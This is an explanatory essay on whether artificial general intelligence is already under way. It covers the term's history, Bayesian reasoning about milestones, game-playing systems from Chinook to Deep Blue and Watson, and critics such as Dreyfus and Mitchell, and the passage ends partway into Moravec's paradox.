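# Whether general AI is already under way, and what counts as evidence of progress toward it

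## What it would mean for general AI to be under way

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a machine that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s, and they disagree about whether anyone has. Computers have overtaken people at one task after another, including chess in the 1990s and Go two decades later, and after each win people argue again about whether general AI is on its way. They disagree partly about the machines, but much of the argument arises because they use "on its way" for several different claims.

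### Narrow, general and superhuman

Narrow AI is a system that its makers built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) observed in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess and maybe at a few basic tasks like multiplication, but at nothing else.

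A superhuman result is a performance above the best people on a stated task under stated conditions. It does not by itself show that a system is close to general AI, because how good a system is and how many things it is good at are separate matters. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) as barely articulate but general. The calculator example is hard to dispute, though plenty of people would dispute the one about language models.

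Other people define AGI differently, sometimes very differently. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). This leaves out any task that nobody pays for. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing at or above the level of top experts on essentially every cognitive task, which no single human can do. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and he counts this among the term's weak points. The definition above uses "nearly all" because it would be unreasonable to require a system to do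 everything.

### An old aim and a newer name

The goal of general AI is older than the term. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer, working from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven problem areas included language, forming abstractions, networks of artificial neurons, creativity and machines that improve themselves, and none was a single task like chess. They thought their inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers was a bigger obstacle than the computers' limits.

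The general problem proved very hard, early forecasts failed, funding rose and fell, and most of the field settled on narrower work that could produce results sooner. By the 1990s the original ambition had become slightly embarrassing. Goertzel told Musser that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked then about building real thinking machines.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first turned up, as far as anyone has found, in a paper about war. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He added that they need not be conscious. What worried him was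 an arms industry that no longer needed people. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this definition, the words "industrial or military" have dropped out, and the worry with them.)

The phrase caught on only after other people reinvented it. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing. Goertzel disliked the implied opposite, "weak AI", partly because a system like Deep Blue was strong at chess without being broadly capable. The philosopher John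 Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, already required that a system learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had made their colleagues lose sight of the larger goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as an insult. She said it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people making no progress, although many of the narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field. Anyone who sorts research into "general" and "narrow" by researchers' stated goals assumes that narrow work does not lead to general AI, which is the point people disagree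 about.

### Effort, path and distance

The claim that general AI is under way can mean that people are working on it, that present work is on a route that leads to it, or that the gap between existing machines and general AI is shrinking. Speakers often shift between these meanings, usually from the first to the other two.

Alchemy shows that people can work for centuries toward an achievable goal using a method that cannot reach it. Capable people tried to turn base metals into gold. They had laboratories, patrons and a literature, and they became good at things like distillation. But they were using chemical reactions, which rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei, and an atom is gold because of its nucleus. No amount of further work with chemical reactions would have produced gold. Physicists did make minute amounts of it from other elements in the twentieth century, but they used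 nuclear reactions.

People can also be on the path to an invention without trying to build it, as medieval craftsmen were on the path to the telescope when they ground lenses for reading glasses. And getting closer to a goal doesn't mean the route leads there. A walker heading for a town across a river gets closer with every step, but can't reach it if the road stops at the bank and there is no bridge.

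Effort is the easiest of the three claims to check, because researchers have counted the projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active project working towards AGI and found 45 in 30 countries. The largest, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic consortium. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 projects in 37 countries.

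Most of the apparent growth comes from the second team searching in more places. When they applied the wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects in 36 countries. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, along with 15 new ones. All these figures are lower bounds, since the researchers relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

The 72 projects are attempts to build AGI, and the rules for counting them matter more here than the totals. A project was active if it had put out anything visible in the past three years, such as a research paper, a website update or a blog post, even if that showed no progress. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, unless the team said outright that it was trying to build AGI, mostly because deep learning would have swamped the list. They noted that some researchers thought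 deep learning could grow into AGI while others thought it fundamentally limited, but did not try to settle the question. The list includes both DeepMind and groups of five people or fewer, and some teams were simulating brains while others wrote programs for formal reasoning. Pei Wang, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that such projects share a vague aim but do not pursue exactly the same goal.

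Since then, building general AI has gone from a marginal pursuit in the field to a central one in the industry. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* describes human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks as the declared goal of the leading AI companies. Burnell and colleagues, who were all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, call AGI a "critical milestone". In September 2026, Musser reports, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Whether or not OpenAI is right, people are clearly trying to build general AI, and some have been trying since the 1950s.

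Researchers have not agreed on how to measure progress toward general AI. Goertzel (2014), surveying AGI research, thought it fairly easy to say what would count as achieving it (a robot that graduates from university, for instance), but found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". Twelve years later, Burnell and colleagues still begin by complaining that no clear framework exists, although other groups have by now proposed definitions that yield a score, as Fortune (2026) reports. Changes to the definition of AGI can also bring it closer without any machine improving. Mitchell notes that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

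### What a result is worth as evidence

A record at chess or Go is supposed to support the path claim, but that claim must be made more precise before any evidence can support it. Here it means that the first general AI will mainly be a development of methods now in use, rather than of methods that replace them. How much should a given result change someone's confidence in that?

It depends on two probabilities: how likely the result is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, however impressive it looks. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where 50% is 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1:

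odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, someone starts out 50% confident that present research is on a path to general AI. Then a program beats the best players at a board game. This person thinks the probability of such a win was 0.9 if the research is on a path and 0.6 if it is not, because a special-purpose method could well have won too. The win therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%.

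It may help to picture a hundred possible worlds. In fifty of them, the research is on a path to general AI, and the program wins in 45 of those. In the other fifty, it wins in 30. The program therefore wins in 75 worlds, and 45 of those are on the path, so after a win the probability that the research is on the path is 60%, up from 50%.

Suppose instead that a system learns a range of unfamiliar tasks without anyone adapting it to them. This is harder, so its probability might be only 0.6 even if the research is on a path to general AI, and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, which raises a 50% starting estimate to about 86% (30 worlds out of 35).

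| Invented result | Probability if on a path | Probability if not | Ratio | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman play at a board game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks unaided | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 40% |

The stronger piece of evidence was less likely to happen on either assumption. It is strong because it would be so surprising if the research were going nowhere. The last column is included because two people can agree on every likelihood and still reach very different conclusions if one of them started out more doubtful.

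If the program had lost at the board game, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, or a quarter, and a 50% probability would have fallen to 20%. On these numbers, a loss would have been fairly strong evidence against the path, while a win is only weak evidence for it. People who already expected the win should barely change their estimate when it comes.

By the same test, the effort going into AGI is little evidence that current methods lead to it. If those methods were a dead end, there would probably not be far fewer AGI projects, as long as the people involved couldn't tell. Alchemists, for example, pursued their projects with methods that could not make gold. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

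Most disputes about milestones are about the second probability. Two people can watch the same match and disagree about it. One thinks a special-purpose trick could easily have won the game, puts the second probability at 0.9 as well, and gets a ratio of 1. The other can't see how anything without some general ability could have won, puts it at 0.2, and gets a ratio of 4.5.

Suppose the program's method goes on to win at nine more board games. The ten wins are weaker evidence than ten independent wins would be, because the same method produced them all. After the first win, everybody should expect more wins at similar games, including those who think the method leads nowhere. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the ratios of 1.5 for each win, which would give 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and raise 50% to more than 98%. That calculation assumes that the wins are independent once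 the truth about the path is fixed, so that a win at the first game would not change the probability of a win at the second.

The second win should be weighed by its probability given the first. If that probability is 0.95 when the research is on a path to general AI and 0.93 when it is not, the ratio is about 1.02. Nine further wins at that rate raise the odds from 1.5 to roughly 1.8, or a probability of 64%. If the games are so alike that the method was bound to win all of them or none, the ten wins count as a single result and the probability stays at 60%.

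Breadth can still be evidence. If one method, left unchanged, wins at ten games that have little in common, a special-purpose trick may be quite unlikely to do the same, so the pattern as a whole can have a high ratio. If the builders reworked the program for each game, or tried thirty games and announced only the ten that went well, a trick could have produced the same wins, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The number of games is therefore a poor guide until we know how much the builders changed between games and how many others they tried.

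## The view that general AI has been under construction since the 1950s

People who hold this view think that researchers began building general AI in the 1950s and have been adding to it ever since. They see the draughts and chess programs of the 1990s as early parts of a system that is still being built. Some of the field's founders talked as if much of the work was already done. By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had programmed a computer to solve simple puzzles and prove theorems in elementary logic, and Simon soon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected them to handle more and more problems until their range matched the human mind's. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the two men "understandably euphoric" in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, even though Hubert Dreyfus was a leading critic of AI.

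Newell and Simon also based their confidence on a theory that a machine which stores symbols and manipulates them by formal rules has everything general intelligence requires. A human brain and a properly programmed computer would then be two examples of the same kind of device. If they were right, a program that proved theorems was already the right kind of system, and researchers only had to make it bigger and organise it better. The theory would also explain why success at one task could be evidence about others.

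Later supporters have made weaker claims. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) classed essentially every AI system then in use as narrow, but thought that many of them contained components, such as classifiers, planners and search algorithms, that might play a part in a future general AI. Shane Legg predicted in 2008 that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s" (quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His forecast is not an argument that general AI was already under way, but it would be odd to make it if he thought nobody had properly begun the work.

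The arguments for the view lean heavily on three famous wins, so it helps to know how the machines worked.

### Draughts, chess and Jeopardy!

Chinook, a draughts (checkers) program from the University of Alberta, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used the same basic method. Each program lists its legal moves, the possible replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds points for advantages such as extra pieces and subtracts them for weaknesses such as an exposed king. It then works back to the current position, assuming each side will choose its best move, and plays the move with the highest guaranteed score.

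A shortcut called alpha-beta search makes this practical. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page credits Newell and Simon with inventing it, and several other people, including John McCarthy, with inventing it independently. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of at least +1. It then considers move B and finds that the first opposing reply it checks leads to a score of −3. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −3, and the program can drop B without checking the other replies. With 35 legal moves in every position, looking eight single moves ahead means scoring about 2.25 trillion positions. If the program always tries the best moves first, alpha-beta cuts this to about three million.

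Marion Tinsley, who had dominated draughts for four decades, beat Chinook in an exhibition match in December 1990 by one win to none, with 13 draws. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) say in *Chinook* that nobody had come closer to beating him in a match in over 40 years. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley, who had told Chinook's developers that he was bored with playing humans, resigned the title and signed a contract to play the program anyway. According to ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers*, the federations then created a separate "Man-Machine World Championship", and Tinsley won the first match for it in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

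By the rematch in 1994, Chinook had better hardware and stored tables of perfect play for endgames of up to eight pieces. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook took the title on 18 August without winning a game. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project, calls the victory "bittersweet" in *World Checkers Champion* (2019). Bostrom's table of game-playing programs records only that Chinook beat the champion. Chinook was good enough to be champion by then, but the evidence that it was better than Tinsley is weaker than the table suggests.

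Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won a six-game rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. The winning machine was a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, which Hsu (1999) says in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* supplied most of its computing power. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function used over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 the year before. The designers had tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, along with terms to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers.

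According to a 1997 article, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, the machine already examined 100 million moves a second when it lost in 1996, so speed alone wasn't enough to win. After that loss, IBM made it possible to adjust the evaluation function between games, so in the rematch Kasparov faced both the machine and a team of people who could revise it.

Deep Blue was narrow even within chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Davis notes that it could not answer whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is: "All that it can do is to generate a next move of extraordinary quality." The draughts program Chinook was just as narrow. A programmer could reuse most of the work on computer chess for draughts, but had to replace the parts that generate moves and score positions.

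Watson, another IBM system, looked broader. In 2011 it beat the two most successful human champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues cover subjects such as history, literature and sport, often with wordplay. Watson analysed each clue, found candidate answers in a large store of text, and ran many separate scoring procedures on the evidence for each candidate. It combined the scores using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions, and buzzed in only if the best candidate scored high enough. Although the clues could be about almost anything, Watson always produced a short answer with a confidence score, and it could not discuss that answer afterwards or play draughts.

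Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and Mitchell notes that IBM later called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Critics call this habit the first-step fallacy.

### Hofstadter's conjecture

The boldest argument for the view goes from the nature of a task to the nature of whatever performs it:

1. Some task, such as championship chess, demands general intelligence.
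2. A machine performs the task.
3. So the machine has at least some general intelligence.

Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw came close to stating the first premise in 1958. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They had an interest in the claim because they had written a chess program themselves, but the idea was not silly. Bostrom lists what a reasonable person might have thought great chess required: learning abstract concepts, thinking cleverly about strategy, making flexible plans, perhaps even modelling the opponent's thoughts. A machine that could do all of this would be useful for much more than chess.

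Douglas Hofstadter put the premise in a form that events could test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about minds, machines and self-reference, he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed not, because any programs that good would not be just chess programs. They would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might decline a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He labelled this a speculation, and it was a good one because a program that could beat anyone at chess but do nothing else would prove it wrong.

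Eighteen years later Deep Blue was exactly that. (The one who got bored, as it turned out, was the human draughts champion.)

The argument from the task is valid, so anyone who thinks Deep Blue had no general intelligence has to reject one of its premises. The second premise is true, because Deep Blue beat the world champion under match conditions, and its narrowness doesn't show that it played badly. They therefore have to reject the first premise, that playing great chess requires general intelligence. People probably found that premise attractive because they confused it with a claim that is true, or nearly so, that people who play great chess use abilities that serve them elsewhere. This doesn't imply that great chess requires those abilities, but the two claims were hard to tell apart until somebody built a machine that played great chess without them.

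Knowing how the machine produced its moves settled whether it was intelligent. Watching the games did not help much. Kasparov, as good a judge of chess moves as anyone alive, said he had seen glimpses of real intelligence and creativity in some of the machine's moves.

People still make the same argument with other tasks in the first premise. When Bostrom was writing, researchers often called adult-level language understanding "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. On that account, anyone who achieved it would already have solved everything else, or be very close to doing so. Chess does not refute this, since language may require general intelligence even though chess did not. But it does mean that the intuition that a task requires general intelligence is weak evidence by itself. Someone who relies on the premise should be able to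 explain why no simpler method would work.

### Matching abilities one by one

A more modest argument does not depend on any single task:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can.
2. Machines have come to match people at one of these tasks after another, and they rarely lose the ground they gain.
3. So machines are getting closer to general intelligence.

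Newell saw the field's history in much this way. His *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* describes researchers tackling one task after another, first with crude programs and then with better ones, so that one could write the history of AI as a "geography of tasks" its systems have performed.

The range of tasks that AI can do has grown. In 2014 Bostrom listed programs that equalled or surpassed the best people at draughts, backgammon, Othello, chess, Scrabble, bridge and *Jeopardy!*. Go programs were still at the level of strong amateurs, and he thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it within three years. He also quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI had succeeded at nearly everything that requires "thinking" but failed at most of what people and animals do without thinking, such as recognising objects.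 That was a fair criticism for a long time, but Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, credits the next wave of neural networks with major advances in recognising images and speech.

Some early programs were less of an advance than they seemed, though. Researchers often answered claims that no machine could ever do some task by building a program that did it in a "microworld", a simplified version of the problem. Many of these programs relied on something like trying every possibility. Bostrom gives the example of a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference. A program looking for a five-line proof can check all 3,125 candidates (5 to the fifth power). A 50-line proof has 5 to the fiftieth power candidates, or about 9 followed by 34 zeros, which is more than any computer will ever be able to check. A program that found the short proof this way could match people only on proofs up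 to a few lines longer.

The bigger difficulty is that "machines" in the conclusion is plural. Chinook played draughts, Deep Blue played chess and Watson answered quiz questions, and none of them could do what either of the others did. Combining them would produce a machine with three skills and no way to learn a fourth. People keep inventing new tasks and learning them, which is why the definition of general AI includes the ability to learn. We could keep building separate champions for individual tasks without ever producing a machine that can learn new ones.

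Newell saw that the map of tasks was incomplete, so he added the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing a problem, recognising things and acquiring knowledge. He called these the "physiology" of intelligent systems. Two programs can perform tasks that are close together on the map but work quite differently. It is therefore useful to ask whether the builders achieved a new success by improving a function that other tasks also use.

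Bostrom's claim about components is the version of the argument that survives this objection, but it has to be checked for each component. Alpha-beta search did spread from game to game, but the thousands of chess features in Deep Blue's evaluation function were useful only for chess, and the chips that computed them had little other use.

### From the perceptron to deep networks

Another way to support the view is to trace a family tree:

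1. The most general AI systems of today are deep neural networks.
2. Deep neural networks descend from the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958.
3. So general AI has been under construction since at least 1958.

A perceptron takes inputs such as points on a grid that are either lit (1) or dark (0). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, a training rule adjusts the weights slightly. Rosenblatt thought it would be hard to write down rules for intelligent behaviour, and easier to build a network and let it learn to tell patterns apart. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence", and in 1959 Rosenblatt described it as "a machine which is capable of having original ideas".

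In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little a perceptron with a single layer could do. For example, it cannot practically compute parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd. The problem shows up with only two points. Suppose their weights are *a* and *b*, and the perceptron outputs "yes" when the weights of the lit points add up to more than a threshold *t*. It should output "yes" when exactly one point is lit, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. It should output "no" when both are dark, so *t* cannot be below zero. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions make the perceptron wrongly output "yes" when both points are lit.

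A second layer avoids it. One unit detects that at least one point is lit, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on only when the first is active and the second is not. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that Rosenblatt had already written about multilayer machines, which the mathematical part of Minsky and Papert's book ignored. In their conclusion, Minsky and Papert said they expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile". Most of the field considered the question closed. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on neural networks, while the symbol-manipulating programs of Newell, Simon and Minsky had the money, journals and graduate students.

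Interest in neural networks came back in the 1980s with backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the weights in every layer. By Mitchell's account, deep networks didn't become the leading approach in AI until about 2010, when large datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods made this possible.

Today's AI does descend from work done in the 1950s, but that work did not progress steadily. For more than a decade, hardly anyone pursued it, and the people most confident that they were building general intelligence were mostly working on something else. In 1970, researchers would have pointed to symbol-manipulating programs as the general AI under construction.

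Dreyfus and Dreyfus warn against this kind of history. They write that the victors of 1970 thought symbolic AI had won because it was on the right track. They call this a "retrospective illusion", since both programmes had ideas worth exploring and deep problems that nobody had recognised. The warning applies equally now that the other programme has won, because any dominant method has predecessors, and it is easy to present them as steady progress towards it.

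The perceptron was an early stage of general AI only if deep networks lead to general AI, which is disputed. Someone already convinced that they do can trace deep networks back to the perceptron and date the start of work on general AI to 1958, but this ancestry gives no one else a reason to be convinced.

### Moving goalposts

The remaining argument is aimed at the critics:

1. Before a machine can do a task, people say that the task requires real intelligence.
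2. Once a machine does it, they say that it never did.
3. So their verdict on the latest success is prejudice, and we should give the machine the credit they promised.

The habit in the second premise is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, she wrote, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. McCarthy said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Bostrom, who quotes him, adds that our standards for what is impressive "keep adapting" to the advances, and that people now hardly regard theorem-proving and equation-solving as AI.

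The effect is real, but the premises treat different groups of people as one. AI researchers themselves made chess a standard for progress in 1958, and they hoped to meet it. McCarthy had complained about other people discounting achievements in AI, but he later discounted chess programs himself. His reason was that they captured some human chess abilities but relied on the limited branching of the tree of moves.

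Discounting a success is sound when the success shows that the task needed less than people had thought. Suppose someone in 1990 gives a chess program a 90% chance of eventually beating the world champion if AI research is on a path to general intelligence, and a 10% chance if it is not. A win would have a likelihood ratio of 9. Then they learn that Deep Blue won with search, special chips and a hand-built evaluation function, and realise that this could easily have happened even if the research was not on that path. They raise the 10% to 85%, and the ratio drops to just above 1. They couldn't have made this revision sooner, because nobody knew how a winning machine would work until there was one. So critics often do discount a success only after the fact, as others complain, but this is often not a flaw in their reasoning.

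Changing what counts as evidence of general intelligence stops being harmless when no result, named in advance, would count. Hofstadter did name a result, a machine winning at chess, and when it happened everyone could see that he had been wrong. He later said "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", as quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, because people learned nothing from the machine about how humans play. He is right to no longer treat the win as a sign of general intelligence, even if that sounds like moving the goalposts, because his failed prediction showed that a machine can win at chess without it.

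Davis agreed that the chess prediction had failed, but he took Kasparov's win in 1996 as proof that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about something deeper. Kasparov could step back from the game, see where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it, and Davis thought this showed the power of abstraction. He added that a later program might beat people at chess anyway, but that the essential point would remain. He may well be right that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. But Kasparov's win could be evidence for this only if his loss the next year was evidence against it.

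A critic who has wrongly claimed that several tasks required real intelligence should have less faith in their sense of what tasks require. This holds even if they were wrong for good and interesting reasons and were right to discount the machines' successes. The next task they name should count for less as evidence, whether machines fail at it or succeed.

People who believe general AI is under construction should also have to say what result would count against their view. If they treat every success as another piece of general AI and every failure as a piece nobody has built yet, they haven't named such a result either.

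## The view that narrow successes are not steps toward general intelligence

Critics of the view that general AI is already being built can accept every result cited in its favor and still deny that those results are progress toward general AI. They hold that the program that beat the world chess champion brought general AI no nearer, and that a hundred more programs like it wouldn't have either.

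In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained of what he called the first-step fallacy. He thought AI researchers were treating an early success as if the remaining steps were sure to follow. He had worked on machine translation, where early demonstrations looked promising, and had come to doubt that a fully automatic system would ever translate well.

Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term and expanded its meaning. In a 2012 passage that Mitchell quotes, he described it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

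One of the two claims in Dreyfus's version, that early success doesn't guarantee the last step, is easy to defend. Plenty of projects start well and fail, and the people running them often can't see the obstacle until they reach it. But a success can be evidence without being a guarantee, like the win in the invented board-game example, which raised a probability from 50% to only 60%.

Dreyfus also claimed that there is no continuum to advance along, and he needs this to conclude that the successes are no progress at all. The monkey makes it look obvious because everyone knows roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. At the top of a 30-metre tree, with the moon overhead, the monkey really is closer, by about one part in 13 million, and no tree will ever get it there. In AI, nobody knows how tall the tree is, so the comparison will mostly convince people who already believed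 its conclusion. (The primates who did land on the moon were descendants of tree-climbers, and they built the rocket with hands that evolved partly for gripping branches. The monkey would still have had no grounds for predicting it.)

### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Dreyfus had been attacking the "assumption that intelligence is a continuum" since 1965, when he wrote that AI researchers were "hypnotized" by it and were near the limit of what they could achieve. Seymour Papert, who would soon write the book on perceptrons with Minsky, answered him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a bad-tempered and often funny memo.

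Dreyfus thought digital computers could handle the class of activities that includes draughts, but not the class that includes chess. Papert replied that the difference was one of quantity. He took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess. Looking six single moves ahead then means examining 7⁶ sequences in draughts, or about 118,000, and 30⁶ in chess, or 729 million. Chess has about 6,200 times as many, but a faster computer can make up the difference. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would get through 729 million in less than four seconds.

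Papert also objected that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the feeble machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Given what happened later, this was the best point in the memo. (Papert didn't always apply it himself, as his dismissal of multilayer networks the next year showed.)

In the memo's most famous story, Papert arranged for Dreyfus, who had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT. The program beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert thought this defense left Dreyfus with a problem either way. If Greenblatt's program didn't count as a significant development, the boundary could lie beyond what most people can do, which would be strange. If it did count, Dreyfus's way of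 locating the boundary had failed.

This is a good argument against a nearby boundary, but it gives much weaker support to the idea of a continuum, since a program that beats a philosopher at chess may still do nothing but play chess. Papert's answer to the charge of stagnation has a similar weakness. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on specialised problems, which an outsider could mistake for a lack of progress. But aviation's pioneers had already flown before engineers specialised, whereas AI researchers had not yet built a generally intelligent machine.

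### Mitchell's continuum argument

The first of Mitchell's four fallacies is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in one area, they assume the whole field is that much further along. Her examples include Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that someone called a "step toward general intelligence".

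Her direct argument for this is short, but her account of how deep networks fail adds to it. These networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. A system that relies on shortcuts can keep improving its score on a reading test without getting better at reading. If enough of AI's successes were like this, higher scores wouldn't be evidence of progress toward the abilities the tests are named for.

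Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, make the more cautious claim that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from a person's, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether a particular advance does apply to both.

At the workshop they were reporting on, the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one possible account of the difference, describing intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". A chess program has a good method and always uses it, whereas an intelligent agent has many methods and must choose among them. Giving a machine more methods doesn't by itself give it the ability to choose. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. He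 thinks intelligence consists of acquiring representations and rules that make problems easier to solve, which leaves a much smaller gap between narrow and general intelligence.

GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's examples because it is capable of few-shot learning. A user types a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. The ability to pick up new tasks is part of the definition of general AI, and Deep Blue had nothing like it. Mitchell could reply that GPT-3's training text contained similar tasks, and that the model was recognising them rather than learning them. Even so, it is hard to argue that GPT-3 was no more of a step toward general AI than Deep Blue.

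In the blog post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, the reviewer guesses that chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 about 1%. By those figures, GPT-3 is a thousand times as general as a chess program and a hundred times short of general intelligence, so in orders of magnitude it is closer to general intelligence than to the chess program. But putting both systems on one percentage scale assumes a continuum, which Mitchell denies. The reviewer agrees with her that the first-step fallacy is real and that researchers often make an advance look less narrow than it is.

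Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, makes a similar point about language models in *AGI Progress Report*. He writes that they have some superhuman abilities, just as a calculator has superhuman abilities in arithmetic, but that people can learn many things that AI systems are far from being able to learn. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who takes a superhuman result as a sign of generality, but it describes language models less well. A calculator's makers chose its operations in advance, and a user can't teach it a new one by typing in three examples, as is sometimes possible with a language model.

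Ng doesn't deny that there is a path, either. He calls current advances "baby steps" and thinks the field has made one year of progress on a journey of perhaps 50 or 100 years. That would be only 1% or 2% of the way, but still more progress than the monkey analogy implies.

### Moravec's paradox and common sense

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the critics another reason to discount success at games. He wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that the senses and the control of the body evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. In his account, perception and movement feel easy because people don't notice the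 older machinery at work.

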